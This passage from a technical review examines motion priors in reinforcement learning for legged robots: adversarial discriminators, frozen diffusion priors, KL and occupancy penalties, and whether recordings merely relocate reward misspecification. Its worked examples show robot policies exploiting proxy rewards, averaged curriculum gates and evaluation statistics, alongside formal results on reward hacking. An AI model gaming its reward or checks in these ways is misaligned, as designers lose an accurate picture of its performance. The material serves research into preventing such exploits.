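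With fixed weights, a policy can neglect one kind of error if reducing it would worsen others that carry more weight. For example, the weights in the *DeepMimic* reward determined whether a robot stood flat or on tiptoe. A differential discriminator changes its emphasis during training. If the hands already match but the ankles do not, the discriminator can most easily distinguish the policy's tracking errors from zero error by looking at the ankles, so it penalizes ankle errors more. Zhang and colleagues report tracking quality comparable to the best hand-designed rewards, with far fewer settings to tune.

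Matching each moment to its own target also prevents the collapse that occurs when a policy can earn style reward with any part of any clip. However, the designer again has to choose a clip and keep the policy synchronized with it. The discriminator still cannot penalize errors that the list of differences leaves out, such as a foot that slips while its pose stays correct.

### Continued training or a frozen prior

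All the discriminators above keep training alongside the policy. If the policy finds a strange movement with a high score, that movement becomes a negative example and its score falls. The same process makes training unstable, because the reward for a given movement can change from one update to the next. Training them together also ties the discriminator to one policy and one task, so Peng and colleagues trained a new one for each policy.

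Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMP*, train the prior first and then freeze it. Their score-matching motion prior is a diffusion model, trained to remove random noise from recorded motion. As Mo and colleagues describe the reward, the program adds noise ε_k to the policy's motion at three strengths k and asks the network to predict it. The error at each strength, averaged over the d motion features, is

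e_k = ‖ε_k − predicted noise‖² / d

and the style reward is

r = exp(−κ · average of e_k/μ_k)

where κ sets the scale and μ_k is a running average of the error at that strength. The network knows what recorded motion looks like, so it predicts the noise well if the policy's motion is similar. One general prior, trained on 100 styles, can act as 100 separate style priors without the original data or further training. Mu and colleagues report motion quality comparable to that of the best adversarial methods. Diwan (2024), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, had already used a generative model of recorded states as a reward in place of a discriminator.

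Mo and colleagues tested both kinds of prior on the same recordings and tasks, with three training runs each. They also added their context method to both. The table gives task returns.

| Task | AMP | SMP | AMP with context | SMP with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 408 | 376 | 467 | 437 |
| Steering | 299 | 496 | 480 | 512 |
| Following a path | 184 | 252 | 302 | 268 |
| Dodging a ball | 424 | 447 | 458 | 471 |
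| Dribbling | 319 | 458 | 456 | 466 |

The frozen prior gave higher returns on four of the five tasks. Adding context removed most of that advantage, which suggests that much of AMP's deficit came from comparing the policy with irrelevant clips rather than from unstable adversarial training. But the table cannot show which prior is harder to exploit, because a prior that constrains movement less would also permit higher task returns. Mo and colleagues leave direct measurement of motion quality to future work.

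A frozen prior protects less against collapse than AMP's discriminator in one respect, because it scores each movement without regard to how often the policy performs it. If walking and running are equally easy to denoise, a policy that only walks earns as much style reward as one that does both. An ideal AMP discriminator would lower the walking-only policy's reward from 0.75 to 0.56. The frozen prior might also encourage collapse toward whichever movement the network denoises best.

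A frozen prior also cannot correct its own mistakes. A diffusion model trained on recorded motion may predict noise well for some odd movement that no recording contains, and it will never learn to reject that movement, even if the policy practises it for billions of steps. The running average μ_k can rescale the reward, but it does not distinguish an exploit from a good movement with the same error. The context method adds a small trainable part to the frozen network, but its denoising loss uses only recorded motions, so it never includes the policy's exploits as negative examples.

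## Behaviour priors and KL regularization toward a reference policy

The adversarial and diffusion priors described so far score a movement after the body has made it. A prior can also be a policy, which assigns a probability to every action in every state. A designer can penalize a new policy for departing from this reference policy, or make the new policy act through it. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Tirumala, Galashov et al., 2020) calls such a reference policy a behaviour prior.

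### The KL-regularized objective

With π for the new policy and π₀ for the reference policy, training maximizes the average of

Σ γᵗ [r_t − β KL(π ‖ π₀)]

where the KL divergence in a given state is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

and β sets how much reward a departure from the reference costs. To see what this does, take a single state and let Q(a) be the expected return after action a, including later penalties. The policy should then maximize

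Σ π(a) Q(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

Now define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/β) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for Q(a) and substituting the result turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. π* multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(Q/β) and then rescales them.

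Suppose one action is an exploit that earns 1 more reward than every other action, and the reference policy chooses it 1 percent of the time. At β = 1, the new policy chooses it with probability 0.01e / (0.01e + 0.99), or about 0.027. At β = 0.1, the factor e becomes e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability rises to 0.996. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for an exploit that the reference policy chooses one time in a million.

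| β | Exploit at 1% in the reference | Exploit at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |

The policy shifts from mostly ignoring the exploit to mostly using it over a narrow range of β. Only the ratio Q/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a β that works for one task may fail for another with larger rewards.

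Tirumala and colleagues point out that the new policy never takes an action that the reference policy never takes. This protection is weak in practice because most policies draw actions from a Gaussian, which gives every action some probability. If Q rises by g per radian of joint angle, the best policy is the reference Gaussian with its mean shifted by σ²g/β. For σ = 0.1 radian and g = 5, the shift is 0.05 radian at β = 1 but 0.5 radian at β = 0.1, which is five standard deviations from the reference mean.

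KL regularization also penalizes a policy much more for taking actions that are rare under the reference policy than for dropping common ones, so it does little to prevent mode collapse. If the reference policy turns left or right with equal probability, the penalty for always turning left is only log 2, or 0.69, per decision. The penalty for always taking an action with reference probability 0.01 is log 100, or 4.6.

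### What the reference policy observes

The effect of the KL penalty depends on where the reference policy comes from. If the reference is a uniform distribution over actions, the penalty becomes an entropy bonus. Many algorithms use this bonus to improve exploration, but it carries no information about how to move. Tirumala and colleagues instead learned the reference policy from solutions to related tasks, alongside the policy itself. The best reference for a set of tasks is then a mixture of the task policies, each weighted by the probability of its task given what has happened so far.

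If the reference policy observed everything the policy observes, it could copy the policy, and the penalty would stop having any effect. The reference policy therefore received only some of the inputs. In one task, a simulated four-legged body had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. It earned a reward of 10 for each part and 50 more for completing both. Most policies learned the walking part and never discovered the reward for moving the box. Training was fastest when the reference policy observed the body and the box but not the targets. That reference policy learned to push the box around, while one that observed only the body learned to wander.

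In a humanoid task, a reference policy that observed only the humanoid's own body learned to move forward with occasional sharp turns. The KL divergence was low while the humanoid ran toward a target and rose whenever a new target made it change direction. The penalty therefore fell mainly on the turns the task required and only lightly on the gait.

These experiments measured learning speed and return, not naturalness. The reference policy was not built from recorded motion, so if every task policy had dragged a leg, the mixture would have dragged it too, and the penalty would have helped preserve the fault. The penalty can make movement human-like only if the reference policy is derived from human movement.

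### From recorded poses to a policy

Motion capture contains no actions, so researchers usually build a reference policy from it in two stages. They first train policies to track the clips, as in *DeepMimic*, and then distil these policies by training one network to reproduce their actions.

Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues did this with 2,707 trackers in *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control* (2018). They trained each tracker on a snippet of roughly two to six seconds from a public motion-capture collection. Just over half of the snippets showed walking, running, jumping or turning, and most of the rest showed hand movements while standing.

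The trackers' actions on an undisturbed run are not enough to learn from. When the researchers replayed those actions without feedback, even a tiny disturbance almost always caused a failure. They therefore ran each tracker 100 times with random noise added to its actions and recorded the actions it would have taken without the noise. The resulting data show how to recover from small errors as well as how to perform the movement.

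The distilled network has two parts. An encoder receives the current state and the next five states of the desired movement and compresses them into a latent code z of 60 numbers. A decoder receives the code and the body's current state and outputs the action. Training maximizes the average of

log π(a_t | s_t, z_t) − w [log q(z_t | z_{t−1}, x_t) − log p(z_t | z_{t−1})]

where π is the decoder, q the encoder, x_t the encoder's view of the coming states and w a weight. The first term rewards the decoder for reproducing the tracker's action. The second penalizes codes that depart from a slowly changing random process p,

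z_t = 0.95 z_{t−1} + 0.31 × noise

which keeps the codes for successive moments close together. Both terms matter. Imitation was best at w = 0.1, and it got worse with a code of only 20 numbers or with a process that made successive codes independent.

For a new task, the researchers discarded the encoder and trained a high-level policy to choose the codes, which served as a latent action space. Rewarded only for reaching targets, the humanoid learned to run to targets that kept moving. In other tasks it changed between walking, jogging and running to match a commanded speed, and jumped over gaps that it saw through a simulated camera. A network trained with w = 0.001 fell more often at the start of this second stage, learned more slowly and ended with a lower return. Merel and colleagues describe the movement as rather human-like, based on video.

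PULSE, by Luo and colleagues, also distils motion data into a latent action space for use in many later tasks. Liao and colleagues built their joystick-steered diffusion model for the G1 in the same two stages.

### What a latent action space still allows

Some latent action spaces exclude nothing at all. *Parrot* (2020) learns an invertible function from codes to actions,

a = f(z; s)

so every action has a code that produces it. Random codes tend to give useful actions, which helps the policy explore at the start of training. But if an exploit earns more reward, the policy can still learn the code for it.

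A compressed code like Merel's excludes some movements, but it is hard to know which. In a hand-designed action space, an engineer can work out the longest possible step from the formulas, but a decoder has no such formula. In one of Merel's tests, on unfamiliar clips that the network imitated badly, searching directly for better codes raised median performance from 43 to 78 percent of the tracker's. The decoder could therefore produce better imitation than it did with the encoder's codes. That search optimized imitation, whereas a high-level policy searches the same space for task reward and may find codes that produce odd movement.

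The high-level policy can also produce codes outside the range on which the decoder was trained. If a code's 60 numbers follow the random process above, its length is nearly always between 5.5 and 10. If the policy sets every number to 3, the length is about 23. The decoder will still output an action, but no tracker provided an example of the correct action for such a code.

In *Neural Categorical Priors for Physics-Based Character Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that a penalty strong enough to keep the codes Gaussian spoils the movement, while a weaker one reproduces the clips well but lets the codes drift away from the Gaussian distribution, so random samples from it no longer give sensible movement. Their network instead chooses from a fixed list of tens to hundreds of codes, so the high-level policy cannot invent a new one. The policy could still choose a familiar code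 at the wrong moment, so they discourage this with a KL penalty toward a second network that predicts which codes are likely in the current state.

This second network initially reproduces the imbalance of the recordings. With a boxing collection, it would almost never produce rare combinations of punches, so a high-level policy exploring near the reference would seldom try them. Zhu and colleagues therefore retrain the network with a bonus for covering all the clips evenly before using it in the penalty. The reference then describes which movements the designers want available, rather than how people in the recordings boxed.

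A policy can also stay near an existing one by building on its actions. In *MaskAdapt* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a frozen base policy controls the whole body, and a second policy adds corrections to selected parts, such as new arm movements during a walk. A discriminator still scores the combined movement, because large corrections can spoil it even when the base is frozen.

### Latent spaces compared with AMP

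Peng and colleagues compared AMP with a latent-space model built from the same clips. They first trained a low-level controller to track the clips, then a high-level policy for each task using only the task reward. The two methods performed comparably on the tasks, and both produced far more natural motion than policies trained without motion data.

The latent-space model learned the tasks faster because even its random codes produced coordinated movement. But training its low-level controller took 300 million samples, while training a complete AMP policy took between 100 and 300 million. The latent-space model therefore needed more training in total for a single task. If ten tasks shared the controller, its training would average 30 million samples per task, and faster task learning could offset that.

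AMP kept the movement more natural because it scores the movement itself throughout training, while the high-level policy could output codes unlike those from the tracking stage. An earlier method added a discriminator to compare the new codes with the old ones, but Peng and colleagues argue that this is still indirect because it checks the codes rather than the resulting motion. Their evidence on naturalness is a video comparison, without ratings or a numerical measure.

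### Diffusion priors steered through their noise

More recent priors generate several actions at once. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *NaP-Control* that models such as PULSE, which choose one step at a time, struggle to keep movement consistent over longer periods. They tracked a large motion-capture collection in a simulator and trained a diffusion model on the resulting states and actions. Given the recent history, the diffusion model turns random noise into a short sequence of PULSE codes, which PULSE's decoder converts into actions.

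Earlier diffusion priors for simulated characters, including UniPhys and Diffuse-CLoC, usually perform a task by reducing a cost while the character moves, as Liao's joystick control does. This is slow and requires a cost with a usable gradient. Chen and colleagues instead keep the diffusion model fixed and train a policy with PPO to choose its starting noise. The noise can serve as a latent action because the same noise always produces the same sequence in the same situation. An extra loss keeps the noise within a stable range, which addresses the problem of latent codes far outside the training data.

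The method gave higher success rates and faster control than earlier diffusion policies, and the character also learned to cross uneven ground. But when its task was to reach a distant point, the character tended to circle the target to keep its momentum instead of stopping there. A prior over short movements would not rule this out, because each stretch of the circle can be natural running even when the whole path does not end at the target. The researchers added a penalty on speed and turning within 6 metres of the target.

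### Holding actions close or holding states close

The circling character illustrates a limit of the KL penalty as well. The penalty compares actions in each state, and small differences in action can add up to a large difference in where the body ends up. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a penalty should compare the states and actions that the two policies actually visit. Their measure is the occupancy

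μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) E[Σ γᵗ · 1 if the policy is in s and takes a at time t, otherwise 0]

which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action.

A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose a reference policy starts out walking and has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of switching permanently to a shuffle. With γ = 0.99, it spends 9 percent of its discounted time shuffling. A new policy that raises the chance to 1 percent, but is otherwise identical, spends 50 percent of its discounted time shuffling. The average KL divergence between the two policies' actions is only 0.007 per step, while the divergence between their shares of time in each gait is 0.55. If shuffling earned 0.1 more reward per step than walking, the new policy would gain about 0.04 per step on average, far more than the action penalty at β = 1.

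Laidlaw and colleagues prove a general version. For almost any penalty on action distributions, however the designer scales it, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalized objective and still does worse than the reference on the true reward, the one that expresses what the designer wants. They prove a positive result for penalties on occupancy. Call the reward used in training the proxy, and let r be its correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Then

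true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

where each gain is the improvement over the reference policy in standard deviations, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancies,

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². A policy can raise the average of the remainder by at most √((1 − r²) χ²), so any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

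For r = 0.8, a policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1 gains at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 in true reward. With the same proxy gain and a χ² of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference. The result does not guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists. It holds only if the new policy visits no combination that the reference never visits, so it does not apply to a policy that runs when the reference only walks.

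A χ² penalty on rare exploits also grows large much sooner than a KL penalty does. If the new policy visits a combination of state and action 1,000 times as often as the reference does, the KL divergence weights that visit by log 1,000, about 7, while χ² weights it by roughly 1,000.

The researchers tested the penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

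| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that followed from training on the proxy alone. In the insulin task, penalties on actions gave no improvement over the reference policy. Slightly smaller doses each look similar to the reference policy's, but together they move a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The advantage of χ² over KL was less consistent. When the penalty compared only states, KL did slightly better in the pandemic task and much better in the traffic task, though its traffic results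 varied enormously between runs. The researchers also picked the best weights using the true reward, which a designer normally cannot measure.

Language-model training already uses a KL penalty on actions, but in that setting it is equivalent to a KL penalty on visited states. A model receives a prompt and produces one response, so its actions determine everything it visits. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the two penalties remain equal even if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of actions leads to any given text. Locomotion is different because many sequences of motor commands lead to the same pose, and simulators often add random disturbances. The success of the KL penalty on actions in language models is therefore weak evidence that it will work for locomotion.

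### Occupancy penalties and motion priors

AMP already holds visited states close, since its discriminator compares pairs of successive states and its loss yields a chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw's method also trains a discriminator d, which estimates the logarithm of μ/μ₀, and then trains the policy with PPO on

proxy reward − (λ/√χ²) · exp(d)

AMP compares the policy with recordings, which don't need to include actions, while Laidlaw's method compares it with a reference policy, which must be able to run in the simulator.

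They also differ in that Laidlaw's penalty keeps growing as a movement becomes more common than in the reference, while AMP's divergence and style reward are both bounded. A large enough task reward can therefore always make it worthwhile for an AMP policy to stop imitating the recordings, so Laidlaw's guarantee does not carry over to AMP.

A penalty on actions has practical advantages for a robot. It can be calculated exactly for Gaussian policies, without a discriminator that changes during training. After a hard push, a penalty on visited states counts the stumble itself as a departure from the reference, even if the policy responds exactly as the reference would. A penalty on actions is zero for that response, although the reference policy is only a useful guide if its training included similar stumbles. None of Laidlaw's experiments involved a moving body, so they do not show which of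 these effects would matter more for gaits.

Neither penalty corrects a fault that the reference policy already has. The trackers behind the distilled priors learned their actions in a simulator, and the *PolySim* experiments showed that such policies can fail badly in a different simulator. If a tracker relies on unrealistic ground contact to balance, the distilled prior learns the same actions, and a policy kept close to that prior preserves the error.

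## Whether motion priors solve reward misspecification or move it

A policy that stays close to a flawed reference keeps the flaws, and every remedy that learns from recordings raises a similar worry. Somebody chooses the clips, fits them to the robot's body, decides which features of the movement the prior receives and sets its weight relative to the task. Training then optimizes the policy against the result, and the policy can exploit any mistake in those choices, just as earlier policies exploited mistakes in hand-written rewards. On this view, which can be called the relocation argument, a motion prior only moves the misspecification from a list of penalties to a collection of recordings.

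### The choices behind a prior

The survey by Li and colleagues supports the premise that a prior depends on design choices. They write that imitation replaces the manual design of a reward with the choice of a similarity measure. They reject the common claims that discriminators need no hand-crafted features or hand-tuned weights. Choosing a discriminator's inputs is much like choosing reward terms, and the scale of each input acts as a hidden weight. If a network receives foot height in millimetres and knee angle in radians, lifting the foot 5 cm changes its input by 50, while a deep knee bend changes it by about 1. The network will at first respond almost entirely to foot height.

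Designers also choose how much weight to give the whole prior. Escontrela and colleagues gave style 0.65 and the task 0.35, while Choi and colleagues gave style only 0.1 and the task 0.9. If both style rewards have AMP's usual form, a policy loses 0.75 of style reward by abandoning the recorded movement. Doing so still increases the total reward if the task reward rises by more than 1.39 with the first weights, or by more than 0.083 with the second. The two task rewards have different scales, so these thresholds are only roughly comparable.

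Choosing and preparing motion clips can take as much design work as writing a reward. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the motion data for their humanoid as "an optimizable component" of training. They select skills and sources, repair the recordings, retarget them, generate more clips by training a tracking policy in simulation, and filter the results. The filter removes clips with unstable tracking, joint-limit violations, inconsistent foot contact, sliding feet or motors that often reach their torque limits. It then balances the collection by speed, gait and smoothness. The team's reward also penalizes several of these faults, including joint-limit violations and sliding feet.

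Lee and colleagues also had to discard clips that depend on objects missing from the simulator. A robot can't reproduce even a flawless recording of someone sitting down on a chair if the chair isn't there.

### Copying an error and exploiting it

When a motion prior is a tracking reward or a discriminator, training by design optimizes the policy to score well under it. But the policy may not be able to exploit every mistake in the prior as it would a mistake in a reward.

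If the recorded dog limps, an ideal discriminator gives the highest average reward to a policy that limps exactly as much as the dog, because a worse limp would be as easy to tell from the recording as no limp. The policy copies the flaw but gains nothing by exaggerating it. A hand-written bonus for time in the air, by contrast, may keep growing as that time increases.

Omitting a feature from the discriminator's inputs is more dangerous than leaving a visible flaw in the clips. If the inputs leave out foot contact, for example, the task reward alone determines whether the policy learns a firm step or a slipping one. The documented exploits of discriminators mostly involve such missing features. The argument that motion priors merely move reward misspecification is therefore strong for missing features but weaker for visible flaws in the clips.

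A policy might still favour one flawed clip in a large collection. AMP's formulas imply that reproducing only a tenth of the recorded movement lowers the average style reward from 0.75 to 0.17. If the style and task rewards have equal weights, this increases the total reward only if the task reward rises by more than 0.58. With the weights Choi used, a rise of 0.064 would be enough.

### What recordings constrain without being asked

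The best reply to the relocation argument is that a motion recording constrains even the joints that nobody thought to mention in the reward. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) shows what can happen without one. Bora trained a simulated humanoid, 1.91 metres tall, with PPO and a hand-written reward. For rough ground, Bora took the settings from a robot that turns with its hips, and so dropped the penalty on waist rotation. The humanoid then kept its waist turned to the 45-degree limit in every time step.

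The problem did not show in the training log, where the twisted policy earned a higher average reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell in fewer episodes (2.8 percent against 5.3 percent). Bora explains that if no reward term covers a joint, its angle depends on its small effects on the other terms. If turning the joint one way always raises the reward slightly, the joint ends up at its limit.

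Bora's solution is to give every motorized joint a penalty or a commanded target, which works only if the designer remembers every joint. A discriminator that received the waist angle would probably have rejected the twisted posture, because people do not walk that way. Bora did not test this, but the dog recordings that Escontrela and colleagues used stopped their robot from vibrating its feet, even though the reward had no term for vibration.

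The same experiment supports the reply that the remaining errors are milder. With the prior, the robot walked slightly too slowly, which most engineers would prefer to a gait too violent to try on hardware.

Choosing clips may also be easier than tuning reward weights. *Learning to Walk in Costume* points out that a reference motion shows what the robot should look like, so engineers can find many problems by eye. They can't check a joint-acceleration weight of 0.00000025 this way. *Perceptive Humanoid Parkour* (2026) also says that human motion reduces reward engineering, but finds that it makes skills harder to chain, because clips in different styles may have few poses in common.

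This advantage shrinks as the collection grows. An engineer can inspect the 4.5 seconds of dog motion frame by frame. Watching the 231 hours that Lee and colleagues started with would take 29 eight-hour days, so they used automatic filters. The thresholds of those filters are again hard to judge by eye.

### Missing movements and unusual bodies

Recordings constrain the policy usefully only if they suit what the robot is doing. AMP's walking-only and running-only collections showed that missing movements can harm the policy. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *ReLoco* that a collection can mislead the policy even when it contains the right movements. They trained Tiangong 3.0, a 64.5 kg humanoid, to walk, run and get up after a fall. In one version, the discriminator compared every movement with all the clips together. In another, the program chose either locomotion or getting-up clips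 based on the robot's posture. The full method also gave the discriminator a separate output for each group of clips.

| Training | Speed error (m/s) | Difference from recorded joint angles (rad) | Got up after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motion prior | 0.07 | 0.294 | 0% |
| All clips together | 0.86 | 0.165 | 94.6% |
| Clips chosen by posture | 0.15 | 0.130 | 90.2% |
| Full method | 0.13 | 0.131 | 96.8% |

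Choosing the clips by posture cut the speed error by more than four-fifths, possibly because the getting-up clips end with the robot standing. A policy compared with all the clips could therefore earn style reward by standing when it should have been walking. The designers had to set two thresholds for the posture rule, one for torso height (0.9 metres) and one for uprightness.

The table also supports using priors. The policy trained without one never got up in the test, even though its reward included a term for raising the torso, so the recordings supplied something that this term did not. However, the team trained each version only once.

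*Learning to Walk in Costume* describes Cosmo, a robot built to resemble a film character. Cosmo's body differs greatly from a person's. Its head makes up 4 kg of its 25 kg weight, and wide decorative shells cover its limbs and feet. The retargeting software ignored the shells, so they passed through each other in the converted clips. No human recording shows how to walk without damaging such a costume.

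The motion-capture clips included a standing pose but covered only fixed speeds, so the team added recordings of Cosmo walking under a conventional model-based controller. When the standing pose was left out, the robot almost jumped as it started to walk. Without the added recordings, it took rapid, ineffective steps and barely lifted its legs. The discriminator was active in both cases, so gaps in the reference motions brought back much the same kind of gait that motion priors are supposed to prevent.

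Stronger imitation did not make up for the difference in body. Raising the style weight from 0.4 to 0.9 made the movement more like the recordings, but the safety score fell from 0.72 to 0.68. That drop is small compared with the scores' spread of about 0.11, so the trade-off is uncertain.

Fu and colleagues adapted 43 retargeted motions to the robot's body by having a tracking policy perform them in simulation and using the results as new references. On average, the share of frames with ground penetration fell from 29 to 0.75 percent, and the share with joint-limit violations fell from 13 to 0.06 percent. An AMP policy trained on the corrected motions got up in about 95 percent of attempts during training, compared with 85 percent for one trained on the original motions, again with one run each. The reward for the correction stage has 11 hand-set terms, so part of the reward design moved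 from training the final policy to preparing its data.

### The hand-set terms that remain

If recordings specified everything about how to move, the only hand-set reward terms left would be goal terms, which reward following commands or, for Tiangong, raising the torso after a fall. The table counts the hand-set terms that several systems use alongside AMP.

| Study | Robot | Goal terms | Other terms | Total |
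|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escontrela and colleagues, 2022 | Unitree A1 (quadruped) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *Learning to Walk in Costume*, 2025 | Cosmo | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Choi and colleagues, 2026 | Unitree G1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Noetix N2 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Booster T1 | 3 | 16 | 19 |
| Fu and colleagues, 2026 | Tiangong 3.0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Lu and colleagues also kept hand-set terms for commands, smoothness, posture, energy and falls, but describe them only as groups.

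The dog recordings replaced 13 style terms in 2022, and the Booster T1 reward has counterparts to all of them except the penalty on excessive torque and the bonus for long steps. The Tiangong reward penalizes waist rotation, although its discriminator already receives the angle of every joint the policy controls.

The counts do not show that all these terms are necessary. Neither the Booster nor the Tiangong study retrained its policy without the penalties, and engineers often reuse a reward that worked before. The costume study did test removal, and without the foot-height term or the stumbling term, Cosmo took faster steps with dangerous spikes in contact force.

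Many of the surviving terms also concern torque, contact force or hardware limits, which a recording of poses captures poorly or not at all. These terms are better evidence that motion data are incomplete than that misspecification has moved into the data. The tasks have also become harder. The A1 only had to follow speed and turning commands, while Tiangong also has to recover from falls.

### When two rewards can never disagree

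Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising an imperfect reward can never make a policy worse. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under the true reward and J₂(π) its return under the proxy, the reward used in training. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

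The proxy reward then ranks π above π′, although π′ is better under the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are unhackable. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with all policies whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On such a set, two rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent or at least one is trivial. The sets of all stochastic policies, all nearly optimal policies and all nearly deterministic policies each qualify. On a finite set of policies, however, every reward has a non-trivial, non-equivalent partner with which it is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the finite-set result,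 that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

An example shows why the policy set matters. Suppose the true reward is 1 for walking, 0.5 for shuffling and 0 for vibrating, while the proxy is 1 for walking and 0 for the other two. If the only policies are pure walking, pure shuffling and pure vibrating, the proxy never reverses the true order. It merely treats shuffling and vibrating as equal. Now allow mixtures:

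| Policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Walks 50%, vibrates 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Walks 40%, shuffles 60% | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The proxy prefers the mixture that vibrates half the time, although the other is better.

A soft style penalty changes the returns but leaves every policy available, so it does not restrict the policy set in the sense the theorem requires, and the combined task and style reward is just another proxy. Even a rule that excluded every policy with a style reward below some threshold would normally leave an open set. So would a limit on joint angles, because many stochastic policies stay within it. Training searches a continuous set of policies, although an engineer choosing among ten finished policies does have a finite set.

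Skalse and colleagues mention imitation learning as an alternative to optimizing a reward. Methods that copy recorded actions directly may fit that description, but *DeepMimic* and AMP imitate by maximizing a reward, so they do not avoid reward misspecification.

The theorem is a limited argument against motion priors because it assumes finitely many states and actions and a fixed reward, whereas a robot's states and actions are continuous and AMP's discriminator changes with the policy. Hackable rewards also do not always lead to bad policies. In the example, pure walking is still the best policy under the proxy, so successful training would find it. Skalse and colleagues suggest weighting each reversal by the chance that training encounters it, and a motion prior may well lower that chance.

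The size of a disagreement between rewards also matters. Suppose two rewards differ by at most e at each step and rank two policies in opposite orders. Under each reward, the policies differ in return, and the smaller of these two differences is at most e/(1 − γ). For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 1, compared with a maximum return of 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This bound would make the idea of a milder error precise, but calculating e for a discriminator requires writing down the true reward first.

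*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives a similar result for errors in the simulator. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states after any action. At γ = 0.99, the paper's simplest bound rules out only disagreements larger than 10,000δ. This bound is 10 for δ = 0.001 and 100 for δ = 0.01, and 100 is the whole range of possible returns. A motion prior does not change the simulator, so it does not improve the bound.

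### Errors outside the reward

Bora argues that the reward is one of several proxies in robot training. A curriculum gate, the test that decides when training becomes harder, is a proxy for competence. An evaluation statistic is a proxy for robustness, and a reference motion is a proxy for a skill the robot can perform. Each can indicate success when the real goal has not been met.

The twisted waist was an error in the reward, and Bora found another in the formula for following speed commands. With the common reward exp(−v²/0.25), a robot told to stand still receives 85% of the maximum while drifting at 0.2 m/s. The formula is nearly flat around zero speed, so drifting raises the total reward if it improves balance even slightly. The policy crept forward whenever the command was zero. Adding a penalty proportional to speed reduced the drift to between 0.01 and 0.04 m/s.

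The curriculum failed when the robot was learning to lift one leg. Its gate raised the lift height whenever the tracking error, averaged over ten joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The hip of the lifting leg missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians, yet the average stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 radians. If the miss lasted 30 percent of the movement, it would add only 0.03 radians to the average. By the same arithmetic, a hip error of 8 radians, more than a full turn, would pass the gate if the other joints were perfect.

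The gate advanced seven times at the fastest rate allowed and never blocked an advance, even though the robot kept both feet on the ground. Checking for falls did not catch this, because a robot with both feet down does not fall. Bora recommends measuring the largest error, checking that the raised foot no longer carries weight, and logging how often the gate blocks an advance.

The policy's evaluation measurements were also misleading. During training, the foot appeared to reach 61 to 69 percent of its target height, but without exploration noise the policy did not lift it at all. The noise had tipped the foot onto its toe while the foot still carried about 360 newtons of load.

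In a separate balance test, sideways pushes from one direction knocked down 88 percent of the robots at 0.5 m/s but only 50 percent at 2.0 m/s. The program had started all the robots together, so every push arrived at the same point in the stride. When Bora spread the pushes over one second and averaged over four directions, the fall rates for walking robots were 3 percent at 0.5 m/s and 47 percent at 2.0 m/s.

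The reference motion for the leg lift was impossible to perform. Bora had written it by hand within the joint limits, but it put the centre of mass 21 cm to the side of the standing foot. Seven changes to the reward, starting states and exploration failed to make the robot stand on one leg, and no reward could have made the reference feasible. Leaning the standing leg by 20 degrees reduced the offset to 2 cm. When Bora played the corrected movement through the joint controllers without a learned policy, the lifted foot stayed off the ground throughout.

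These results support a broader version of the relocation argument. A motion prior might have prevented the twisted waist, but it would not have corrected the averaged gate or the synchronized pushes. The impossible reference is weaker evidence against recorded motion, because a person performed each recorded movement. Bora notes that human motion remains approximately feasible after retargeting, though it may not on a body like Cosmo's.

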